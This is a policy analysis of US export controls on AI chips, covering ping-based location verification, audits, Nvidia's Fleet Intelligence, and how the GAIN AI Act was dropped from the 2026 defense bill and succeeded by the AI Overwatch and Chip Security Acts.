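Cheating is easier when the inspector accepts slower replies. Suppose a Malaysian data center has a poor connection and its best reply to Singapore takes 30 ms. If the inspector accepts this as normal, a chip in Shenzhen with a direct fiber line could pass too. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private lines to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. But even at the speed of light, a signal takes at least 17 ms to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back, so a limit under 17 ms would rule out a chip in Shenzhen. A data center that can't meet the limit would need a closer landmark server or some other kind of check.

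Distances are shorter near China's borders. Nanning, a large city in southern China, is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a landmark server in Hanoi would need a chip's reply within about 2 ms to rule out Nanning. For users close to a border, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests supplementing the delay with data about the network, though that data isn't enough on its own. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmark servers near places where smuggling is likely and requiring owners to register each chip at a particular site.

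The method can't identify a building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Singapore is about that far from the data centers across the water in Malaysia, so a check might not tell them apart. That would be a problem under the 2025 text of the Chip Security Act, but it matters little under the later versions, which are only about destinations of concern.

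All of this assumes that the key stays inside the chip and that the landmark servers report accurately. If someone extracted a chip's key, another computer could respond in the chip's place. If someone took control of a landmark server, they could make it report any distance.

### What the checks would miss

A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Alibaba rented Nvidia chips from Megaspeed in Southeast Asian data centers, which was generally legal at the time. Those chips would have passed every location check. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it can't buy. Enforcing it will require checks on cloud companies' customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power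 each customer gets, but rate them as only moderately effective.

The checks also can't find a chip that doesn't respond. It may be in China, in a crate, broken, or in a Malaysian data center with no outside connection. Chips can't respond while they are in transit or storage, so the checks wouldn't reveal a diversion on the way to the buyer as it happened. Anyone checking would notice the missing chips only if the rules set a deadline for bringing chips online.

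Location checks would also miss most chips that have already been smuggled. Someone running banned H100s in China has no reason to install a location update, and the Chip Security Act would not require one until someone moved or transferred the chips. The checks would mainly make it harder to smuggle more chips, beyond the several hundred thousand that may have reached China by the end of 2025.

A chip's failure to respond to a location check can still be useful evidence. One broken chip in a shipment of 1,000 is no cause for concern, but if 600 never respond, BIS has a good reason to investigate, and it knows which company sold them. CNAS sees a major benefit in being able to trace particular missing chips back to the exporters and middlemen who handled them. Reliable records would also replace much of the guesswork in estimates of smuggling.

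### Are audits and attestations good enough?

The later versions of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept audits instead of pings. Avellar and Grunewald compare these and other methods that they think the government or companies could introduce in about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Little | Companies can forge documents |
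| On-site inspection | High | A lot | Expensive, and buyers can stage the site |
| Live video inspection | Medium | Some | Buyers can stage the scene or fake the video |
| Recalling chips at random | High | Some | Needs a registry and secure storage abroad |
| Pings | High | Little | Can't find chips that are offline |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results. The high rating for inspections holds only if inspectors do much more than read labels. According to a December 2024 press investigation that Allen described to the House science committee, smugglers had copied serial numbers from servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection. In the Super Micro case, the alleged preparations for the Commerce Department's visit came a year after that report.

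An inspector can defeat this trick by switching on a server and having its chips sign a challenge, which a dummy can't do. This takes longer than reading stickers, but a random sample is enough to catch a large theft. If 200 chips out of 1,000 are missing, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of them about 89% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 99% of the time. The inspector has to choose the sample, and the buyer must not know it in advance.

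Random recalls work in a similar way without a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, and one American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s a year. Avellar and Grunewald think recalls would add little work for owners, though embassies would need trained staff and somewhere safe to keep the chips.

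Audits can also be slow. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it initially found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia said it had accounted for substantially all of them only after it visited more warehouses. Pings could have quickly confirmed the location of running chips, but inspectors would still have had to visit the warehouses to check the chips stored there.

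Attestations are cheaper than either method but depend more on trust. An American cloud company that owns and runs a data center in Japan knows whether its chips are there, and it would risk a great deal by lying. A seller that has handed its servers to someone else knows much less. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case deceived the company's own compliance staff, so those employees could have signed a false attestation in good faith. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act reduces this risk by requiring continuous control over the chips.

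Pings and audits work best together. Avellar and Grunewald would use pings as a routine check and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

### Can chipmakers do it?

Nvidia had already built a version of location tracking when the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "untested" and "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that the company had been demonstrating the technology privately for months.

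Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances adds to the evidence. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review thought these assurances went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had earlier quoted Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", which makes Foster's account easier to believe. Foster also said he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't already using such tools voluntarily.

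Other evidence supports this. Engineers have built a rudimentary ping-based check on Nvidia's H100. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters in May 2025 that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips. But Google runs its own data centers and has no reason to falsify where its chips are, so its experience is little evidence of how the checks would work on a buyer trying to hide them.

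The cost seems small. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. The top of that range is about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The estimate excludes what customers would spend installing the software and what anyone would spend investigating failures.

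Investigating failures could be the harder part. Suppose a million chips had to respond to regular location checks, and 0.1% failed to respond each month because of ordinary faults. BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a month, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the act to create work for only about ten more employees. Companies would have to resolve most of these cases themselves. A public trial could measure the rate of false alarms, and a team hired to cheat the system could measure how often it misses a real diversion. It is therefore fairer to call the checks untested than infeasible, and lawmakers can address that criticism by starting tests rather than rejecting the requirement.

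### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's version is part of Fleet Intelligence, free software that the company announced in December 2025. Nvidia first presented it as a way for data center operators to monitor their chips' health and inventory. The software was optional, and Nvidia planned to offer it on Blackwell chips first. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorized places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The feature uses the chips' confidential computing functions, which protect data during processing and can prove a chip's identity.

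On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Customers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue to inspect sites. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date.

The timing suggests political pressure, since Nvidia made the announcement three days before Huang testified to the Senate. Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the company had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

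The requirement covers the right kind of customer, since CNAS's second smuggling route runs through cloud companies that act as fronts. But it is narrower than the Chip Security Act:

- It applies to neoclouds, so it may not reach a front company that claims to be in some other business.
- Nvidia wrote the rule and could drop it or grant exceptions when the political pressure eases.
- AMD and other chipmakers don't have to follow it.

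Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data center chips when Nvidia made the announcement. That is a sizable trial but a small share of the chips in use, since Nvidia had a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips a year earlier. It also provides little evidence about smuggling so far, because customers chose whether to install the software, and smugglers are the least likely to install it.

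### Do location checks need a backdoor or a kill switch?

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches, and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

In a location check, the server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server identifies the chip from the signature and measures how long the reply took. It does not need to read the chip's memory, see what it is computing or give it orders. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that software experts have said Nvidia could add location checks without compromising the security of its products. Nvidia's own conduct supports their view, since it built Fleet Intelligence while continuing to reject backdoors.

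*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also describes chips that would go further by working out their own location and restricting themselves in countries under export controls. In a May talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed combining proof of location with time-limited licenses for chips. A chip that stops working when its license expires has a kill switch. A bug in the licensing system, or an attack on it, could shut down lawful data centers too.

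Even a simple check carries some risk. New firmware can contain bugs, and a database showing where every advanced chip is would be valuable to spies and thieves. CSIS points out that the act would require the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms don't introduce exploitable weaknesses. But CSIS says the draft it examined did not explain how to verify a chip's location if someone broke into the secure part of the chip, or what would happen to a user who faked the signal. Commerce would have to settle both questions in its rule.

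#### China's questions about the H20

In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's cybersecurity agency questioned the company about possible backdoors in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. This is poor evidence of a real backdoor, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and so has reason to make Nvidia's look unsafe. But it does show that the industry's worry about foreign trust is realistic. American politicians were openly discussing ways to track and disable exported chips, and a foreign buyer can't easily tell which of those ideas have been built into a product.

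Chinese data centers could also block outside connections. In a reader comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), David Leppik pointed out that a remote management system cut off in this way could only do nothing or disable the chip. The same choice applies to location checks. If a chip shuts down whenever it loses contact, smugglers can't use it offline, but neither can a bank or laboratory with good reasons to keep its network closed. Letting the chip keep running protects honest customers from an accidental shutdown but also lets smugglers use it offline.

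The Chip Security Act does not order Commerce to require that chips shut down when they fail a location check. A chip that had reached China could keep working, and BIS would have to act against the people who bought and sold it. Such action could still badly hurt a smuggling ring that depends on repeat orders. In the Super Micro case, the purchases allegedly went on for two years. If the first servers had failed a location check in 2024, BIS could have stopped the later shipments before they left.

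## How the GAIN AI Act was added to the 2026 defense bill and dropped

Sponsors tried to attach both bills to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the version it passed in October 2025, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text two months later. The Chip Security Act was not in either chamber's version.

The annual defense bill was the obvious place to add the GAIN AI Act. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has come through that bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The 2026 act has a title on AI and other emerging technologies, and more AI provisions elsewhere in its 1,259 pages.

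### Into the Senate bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill 26 to 1 in July 2025, before Banks and Warren filed GAIN on September 2. Two days after that filing, the committee's chair, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, proposed a manager's amendment to replace the committee's text with a longer one. The longer text included GAIN on page 80, according to Akin.

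Wicker's amendment also contained provisions unrelated to chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) lists sanctions on Chinese state-owned entities that finance opioid trafficking, penalties for countries that wrongfully detain Americans, and the repeal of a 2019 sanctions law against Syria's Assad government. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had already approved the opioid and detention measures. GAIN had not gone through that stage, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained about this the next day.

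On September 12, Senator Jim Banks's office described GAIN as "included" in the defense bill, but the Senate had not yet agreed to Wicker's amendment. Akin and Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) both reported that later that month David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, asked Senate Republicans to take GAIN out. Removing it would have been easy at that point, since Wicker could still change the amendment.

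GAIN stayed in the Senate's bill. On October 9 the Senate agreed to Wicker's amendment by unanimous consent and then passed the whole bill 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* described GAIN as part of a package of "noncontroversial" amendments, although the White House's AI adviser was trying to remove it.

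Any senator could have objected to unanimous consent, and Sacks evidently persuaded none to do so over GAIN. But an objection would have held up everything else in the amendment, and a senator who disliked GAIN could expect the negotiators to change or remove it later.

### Left out of the House bill

The House acted on the defense bill a month before the Senate, and members tried to add both chip bills to it. Huizenga's amendment was a version of the Chip Security Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). Moolenaar submitted the GAIN AI Act in nearly the same words as the Senate amendment, in another House document with the same title.

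Huizenga's text was close to the softened draft of July. It specified that Commerce did not have to require hardware-based location verification. It also looked unfinished. The drafters had left "??" in place of one deadline, and next to the record-keeping clause they had written, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

Members submitted more than 1,100 amendments to the House bill. Under the House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-255* (2025), the House could consider only those that the committee listed. The House passed the bill 231 to 196 on September 10. The bill did not include GAIN or the Chip Security Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). It also did not include the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns cloud rentals.

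The Rules Committee probably kept the two amendments off its list. The Foreign Affairs Committee has jurisdiction over export controls and had not yet approved either bill. The absence of all three chip measures suggests that House leaders wanted to keep the whole subject out of the defense bill.

Getting onto that list could matter a great deal. For example, the Rules Committee voted 7 to 4, against its chairwoman's wishes, to let the House consider repealing the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq, and the repeal ended up in the final bill.

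The Senate's bill seems to have omitted the Chip Security Act as well, which would have left the negotiators no text of it to accept or reject. FDD Action, which later endorsed the act, published a guide to the provisions it supported in the two chambers' bills. The guide lists GAIN, in the Senate bill only, but not the Chip Security Act.

### The rewrite and the stand-alone bills

Two weeks after the Senate vote, Banks announced changes to GAIN and told Bloomberg Government that they included "nothing that alters it or the intent of it". But the stand-alone bills that followed covered fewer countries and chips and added a license exemption for trusted American companies.

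The Senate had already passed the provision, but the negotiators did not have to use its wording, and a rewritten version with fewer opponents had a better chance of staying in the bill. They were probably considering the rewritten version by mid-November, because Axios then described the measure as including exemptions for "trusted" entities, which the September amendment lacked. Amazon and Microsoft had responded well to the changes.

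The stand-alone bills gave GAIN a second route into law. The House bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee on October 31, and BillTrack50 shows no further action on it. The Senate referred its version to the Banking Committee on November 6.

Passing the GAIN AI Act as a stand-alone bill would have been much harder than adding it to the defense bill. Each stand-alone bill would have needed time in committee and on the floor, and then the signature of a president whose staff opposed it. Trump wanted a defense bill anyway, but a stand-alone GAIN bill would have given him no other reason to sign. In 2025 the stand-alone bills were probably more useful for publishing the new text and showing who supported it than for making it law. The Senate bill had three sponsors from each party, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

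Senator Jim Banks's side also kept trying to make the GAIN AI Act attractive to Trump. *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025), from his office, called the bill an "America-First right of first refusal".

### The White House turns to the House

The appeal did not work. On November 19, Axios reported that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's dealings with Congress, had joined Sacks's effort. Axios therefore rated GAIN's chances of inclusion "slim to none." The next day, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that officials were urging members to reject the measure.

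In September Sacks had concentrated on Senate Republicans. The officials who made calls in November also talked to House leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Pressure was more likely to work in the House because Republicans there only had to decline the provision, while Senate Republicans would have had to give up something their own chamber had passed.

Administration officials disagreed about chip exports. Huang had asked Trump to discuss AI chip sales with Xi Jinping, but the request set off infighting among officials and failed, Axios reported. Key cabinet members opposed selling China even a downgraded Blackwell chip, according to Transport Topics. But officials who wanted to refuse those sales did not need GAIN, because the administration could already deny the licenses. GAIN would have reduced the administration's freedom to decide.

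*The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (Fedasiuk, 2025) called the lobbying "one of the more baffling policy reversals" of Trump's second term. But the opposition to GAIN itself was fairly consistent. Sacks had opposed it since September, and the administration had reopened H20 sales to China before Banks and Warren filed the act.

### Huang's visit and the final text

In early December, two people familiar with the negotiations said GAIN was unlikely to be in the final bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

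Huang met Trump on December 3 and then the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Brown reported that before the second meeting, Huang told reporters he shared concerns about selling AI chips to China but did not think restrictions had slowed its progress. Most of the Republicans who attended would not discuss what Huang told them. Mike Rounds said senators were still open to a wide range of policies.

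By early that afternoon, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) had reported that lawmakers had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, though its source said this could still change.

The meetings probably had little effect on the outcome, since GAIN's prospects had been poor for two weeks and the senators Huang met were not negotiating the defense bill. The meetings mattered more for the stand-alone Senate bill, which was before those senators' committee. China hawks were also working on the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Act, which would have written the existing limits on chip sales to China into law.

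Huang's earlier lobbying is a more plausible cause. Axios credited him with convincing key officials that it was good for an American company to serve the Chinese market. If that is right, Nvidia's "lobbying win" came mostly from persuading the White House, which then lobbied Congress.

The negotiators reached agreement on the evening of Sunday, December 7, according to MeriTalk. The next day, the Armed Services committees released the text, which did not include GAIN, and Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China.

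The House passed the agreed text on December 10, the Senate passed it without changes on December 17, and Trump signed it on December 18.

### Who could say no

The leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated the final text without a formal conference committee. Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat, represented the Senate, and Mike Rogers and Adam Smith represented the House. They needed a bill that House Republican leaders would bring to the floor, that could get 60 votes in the Senate if anyone tried to block it, and that Trump would sign.

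GAIN needed all of these people to accept it, or at least not to fight it, so one firm refusal from someone whose support the others needed was enough to block it. The people who told reporters that GAIN had been dropped did not say who had refused, but the House Republican leaders most likely did. The White House was lobbying them directly, and they had no House version of GAIN to defend.

The GAIN AI Act was easier to reject because the House bill had no matching provision. If the House had adopted Moolenaar's amendment, both bills would have contained nearly the same provision, and dropping it would have meant overriding both chambers. Instead, House negotiators could treat GAIN as a Senate request that they could turn down or trade for something else.

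Negotiators turned down many such requests. The American Institute of Physics reported that negotiators also left out a House bill to bar federal grants to researchers with ties to "hostile foreign entities" and a Senate provision restricting foreign contracts at universities that do research for the Defense Department. House Armed Services Committee Democrats said the final bill had removed or amended many "partisan riders and poison pills" from the House version.

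Supporters might have been able to pass the bill with the GAIN AI Act over a veto. The final bill, without it, passed both chambers with more than the two-thirds needed for an override. It got 312 votes in the House, where 283 would have been enough, and 77 in the Senate, where 65 would have been enough. Congress had also overridden Trump's veto of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021.

But those votes were for a bill that Trump supported. If he had vetoed it over GAIN, some Republicans would have switched sides, and 30 in the House would have been enough to sustain the veto. GAIN's supporters would also have had to risk a $900 billion defense bill for one provision on chips. The White House probably didn't need to threaten a veto, and Axios and Bloomberg Government described only phone calls and private appeals.

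### The White House could block more easily than add

In the same weeks, the White House was trying to add a ban on new state laws regulating AI to the defense bill. Trump asked for it publicly, and House Republican leaders pressed for it privately. Senior lawmakers still rejected it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Reed called it a giveaway to big technology companies.

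On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the proposed ban on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final text did not include the ban.

So the White House did not control the negotiations. The president and House leaders backed its position on state AI laws more openly than they seem to have backed its position on GAIN, but it still lost on state laws. The outcomes differed because winning on state laws required Democrats to agree to a new provision, while winning on GAIN only required House Republicans to leave one out.

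Democrats could in principle have demanded GAIN in exchange for their votes, since Warren and Schumer both sponsored it. But they had other demands, and withholding votes from the defense bill over chip sales would have been risky.

### Why the limits on investment in China survived

The best comparison for GAIN is the Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act, originally written by John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. It too was in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's, and China hawks supported it for similar reasons. But a version of its limits on American investment in Chinese technology became law.

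Under the final text, American companies and investors must report to the Treasury Department when they invest in certain sensitive technologies in China and some other countries. Treasury can block deals and has new powers to sanction foreign firms tied to China's military or surveillance networks, Fox News reported. These rules seriously restrict business, so the negotiators cannot have rejected GAIN simply because it was tough on China or interfered with private companies.

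| Measure | In the Senate bill | In the House bill | White House position | In the final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Yes | No | Lobbied against it | No |
| Limits on investment in China | Yes | No | No reported campaign against them | Yes |
| Ban on new state AI laws | No | No | Lobbied for it | No |

The comparison also shows that other provisions made it into the final agreement without being in the House bill. For example, FDD Action lists a joint drone program with Taiwan only in the Senate's bill, and the final agreement included it.

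The White House's opposition is therefore the most important difference between GAIN and the investment limits, but not the only one. A source told Nextgov/FCW that the investment bill had "a strong amount of lawmaker support". GAIN divided the technology industry, with Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association on one side and Microsoft and Amazon on the other. It was also only three months old when negotiators were deciding, and Banks had rewritten it halfway through that period. This comparison alone can't show which difference led to GAIN's removal, but the timing fits the White House explanation best, since the reports of GAIN's collapse followed the calls to House leaders.

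### What the Senate's 77 votes meant

In October the Senate passed GAIN as part of the defense bill, which also covered military pay, weapons programs and about $925 billion in spending. Senators never voted on GAIN by itself, but supporters treated the vote as a vote for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation announced that the Senate had passed the act, and its president, Brad Carson, called this "a major win", MacKenzie wrote.

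| Vote | Was GAIN in the text? | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| House version, September 10 | No | 231 | 196 |
| Senate version, October 9 | Yes | 77 | 20 |
| Final text in the House, December 10 | No | 312 | 112 |
| Final text in the Senate, December 17 | No | 77 | 20 |

The Senate vote totals on the defense bill were the same with GAIN and without it. Individual senators may have changed their votes, and much else in the bill had changed, so this doesn't prove that GAIN affected nobody's vote, but there is no sign that it changed overall support for the bill. In the House, the final text got 81 more votes than the first version, but neither version included GAIN, so it can't explain any of the increase.

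The December votes don't show that Congress had turned against the GAIN AI Act, because even a senator who strongly supported it had to choose between a defense bill without it and no defense bill.

The sponsors of the stand-alone bills are better evidence of support, because those bills contained only GAIN. Six senators and five House members, from both parties, sponsored them, a respectable number for a new bill but far from a majority. Many other members may have agreed, but Congress never held a vote that would have shown how many were willing to oppose the White House over GAIN.

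## The Chip Security Act and GAIN's successor in the 2027 defense bill

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Banks and Warren had replaced the GAIN AI Act with a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, which drops GAIN's right of first refusal and leaves the Commerce Department to protect American supply.

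### From a buyer's right to a government finding

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first AI Overwatch Act on December 18, 2025. Trump signed the previous defense bill, which did not include GAIN, the same day. He had announced H200 sales to China ten days earlier. Mast's six original cosponsors were all Republicans, including Huizenga and Moolenaar, who led the House versions of the Chip Security Act and GAIN.

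Banks and Warren introduced their version, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026, with Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. In February, Warren had called the planned bill a "re-work" of GAIN. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps GAIN's technical thresholds, including the memory bandwidth test that covers the H20. It also keeps the exclusion for chips not meant for data centers and the coverage of sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. But American buyers would no longer get notice of a Chinese deal, time to respond or any right to the chips.

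The supply test also changed between the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) and the Senate bill.

| | GAIN (S. 3150) | House AI Overwatch Act, as introduced | Senate AI Overwatch Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Americans claim the chips? | Yes | No | No |
| Who certifies that Americans won't lose out? | The seller | Commerce | Commerce |
| What must the certificate cover? | No backlog of American orders, now or foreseeably within 12 months | No harm to American supply, and enough parts, such as memory, to meet all American demand | No harm to the defense industrial base, including American supply of chips and their main parts |
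| Separate ban on the most powerful chips | No | No | Yes |
| License exemption for trusted United States persons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The House test would have been close to a ban in early 2026. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for the year, so Commerce could not truthfully have certified that there was enough for every American buyer. That would have blocked the sale of even H200s already in a warehouse, although selling them would not delay anyone's order. Under the Senate test, Commerce considers only the effect of the sale itself, so it could approve existing stock while refusing newly made chips.

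Both tests improve on GAIN's in one way, by naming memory, the part that an H200 and a Blackwell B200 most directly compete for.

FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) endorsed the Senate bill partly because "U.S. orders for advanced chips should come before China." The certificate doesn't quite do that, because it concerns an export's effect on American supply and doesn't require a seller to serve its customers in any particular order. An American startup with an overdue order could complain to Commerce or Congress, but the bill gives it no claim to the chips.

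American buyers therefore keep some priority, but a much weaker one. The change removes several of GAIN's problems. A rival could no longer block a sale by asking for chips it didn't want, and one late delivery would not automatically stop an export. But the change also removes GAIN's best source of evidence, a portal showing which chips Americans had tried to buy. Commerce, which wants to approve the license, would have to judge American demand without it.

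The new Senate bill improves the trusted-company exemption by citing section 742.6 of the export rules, which S. 3150 had left out. As introduced, the bill would give cloud companies that supported GAIN for the exemption what they wanted.

### Which chips the Senate bill would ban

The Senate bill divides advanced chips into two groups. Commerce could license "covered" chips for China after making its certifications, but it would have to refuse every license for "restricted" ones. A data-center chip is restricted if it meets either of these tests:

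- It has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21.
- Its maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026, and it meets one of three lower limits: a TPP of 4,800; a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

The first test separates the H200 from Blackwell. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Its die is roughly 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. Both figures are under the limits, though density only narrowly. A B200 is more than twice as fast, so its TPP is well over 21,000.

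The second test would stop Nvidia from designing a better chip for China that stays just below Blackwell. A new processor with a TPP of 5,000 would be banned, even though Commerce could still license the older H200, which is three times as powerful.

But the second test leaves out memory bandwidth. A new chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 would stay within all three limits no matter how fast its memory was. It would still be a covered chip, so Commerce would have to make the certifications before licensing it. A designer who wanted the best chip that could still legally reach China would therefore probably build another H20 with faster memory.

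In *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), published by his office, Senator Jim Banks presented the ban as writing "President Trump's prohibition" on the most capable chips into law. That fairly describes the ban on Blackwell chips, which the administration had not allowed Nvidia to sell to China. It leaves out that the bill would also cancel every license already issued for covered chips, including those for H200s that Trump had decided to allow.

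After that, Commerce would have to reject every new application for covered chips within one business day. This ban would last until two weeks after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly to resume sales or keep the ban in place by never finishing it.

The strategy would have to address whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is the main dispute between Nvidia and the China hawks. Mast's bill assigned that question to the director of national intelligence, while the Senate bill would have the commerce secretary answer it with other officials, in coordination with the director. That change would make it easier for an administration to reach the finding that suits its sales policy.

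### An example: 10,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company

Suppose Nvidia applies under the Senate text to send 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in China, after the administration has delivered its strategy and the two weeks have passed.

Commerce and the other reviewing departments first decide whether they want to approve the sale. If they do, Commerce must send Congress the application and the proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it sends them between July 10 and September 7. It has to report how many chips are involved, who will use them and on what conditions. It must also certify that:

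- the buyer has not supported the Chinese military, intelligence services, surveillance or cyber operations, and will not do so;
- the sale will not harm the defense industrial base, including American chip supply;
- the sale will not harm America's technology leadership or its lead over China in total installed computing power; and
- the sale will not harm national security.

If the 10,000 chips come from old stock, the supply certificate is easy to justify. If Nvidia has to make them, the chips will need 60,000 stacks of memory, enough for up to 7,500 B200s, or about 0.2% of the Blackwell backlog reported in late 2025. The bill sets no minimum for harm, so a strict official could refuse the sale over the loss of those B200s, while one who favored exports could call the loss negligible.

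The certificate about computing power is harder to sign. Every chip that goes to China adds to China's total, so under a literal reading, any sale shrinks the American lead. Commerce would probably count only significant effects, since otherwise the licensing process would be pointless. Courts and later administrations might not agree on what counts as significant.

American firms that wanted 6,000 of the chips would have no part in this process, whereas GAIN would have required Nvidia to sell to them first.

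Congress would have a month to object, but stopping the sale would be difficult. Mast's bill provides a fast procedure for a joint resolution against a license, and a resolution enacted in time would block the license. Enactment requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and a president whose own Commerce Department had approved the sale would seldom sign. The month is more useful for publicity, because members could learn of a large sale and question officials about it before the chips shipped.

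FDD Action's endorsement in the spring cited an estimate by Chris McGuire to warn that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. Nvidia had one quarter of licensed Hopper sales, worth $2.4 billion, which would buy about 89,000 H200s, or 3% of three million. Beijing's import restrictions account for much of the difference, so the low sales don't show that Washington's licensing rules would have kept the total down.

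### What the MATCH Act adds

A ban on chip sales is less effective if China can make its own substitutes. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment for making advanced chips, particularly machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. According to Faisal, partner governments would have 150 days to align their export controls with those of the United States.

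These machines need regular maintenance, so restricting service also affects tools that Chinese factories already own. An earlier version would have banned servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened it so that ASML and similar companies would need American permission instead. ASML expects China to supply about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

The act partly addresses the Information Technology Industry Council's warning that foreign toolmakers gain when the United States acts alone, since it would press allies to accept the same limits. That pressure could also anger the allies, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would bear much of the cost of an American policy.

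### Committee votes and the Senate package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three bills between January and April 2026, including the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. This fixed a weakness in the 2025 campaign, when GAIN reached the defense bill without going through the committees responsible for export controls.

In the Senate, the three bills went into the manager's amendment to the defense bill. *Tech* (2026), a July 15 news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, cited multiple sources for their inclusion and called it "a big win for China hawks". The technology industry still strongly opposed the bills, and the administration had not taken a public position on any of them.

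The version of the Overwatch Act in the manager's amendment shortened the ban on chips like Blackwell from two years to 18 months, according to the same report.

The ban in the Senate bill as introduced has no end date. Commerce could not change the technical limits until 24 months after it delivered the strategy, and then only with notice to Congress and a majority vote of an interagency committee. People who described a two-year ban probably meant this freeze, and Faisal's phrase "at least 18 months" fits this reading. If so, sales would remain illegal after the period ended until Commerce raised the limits.

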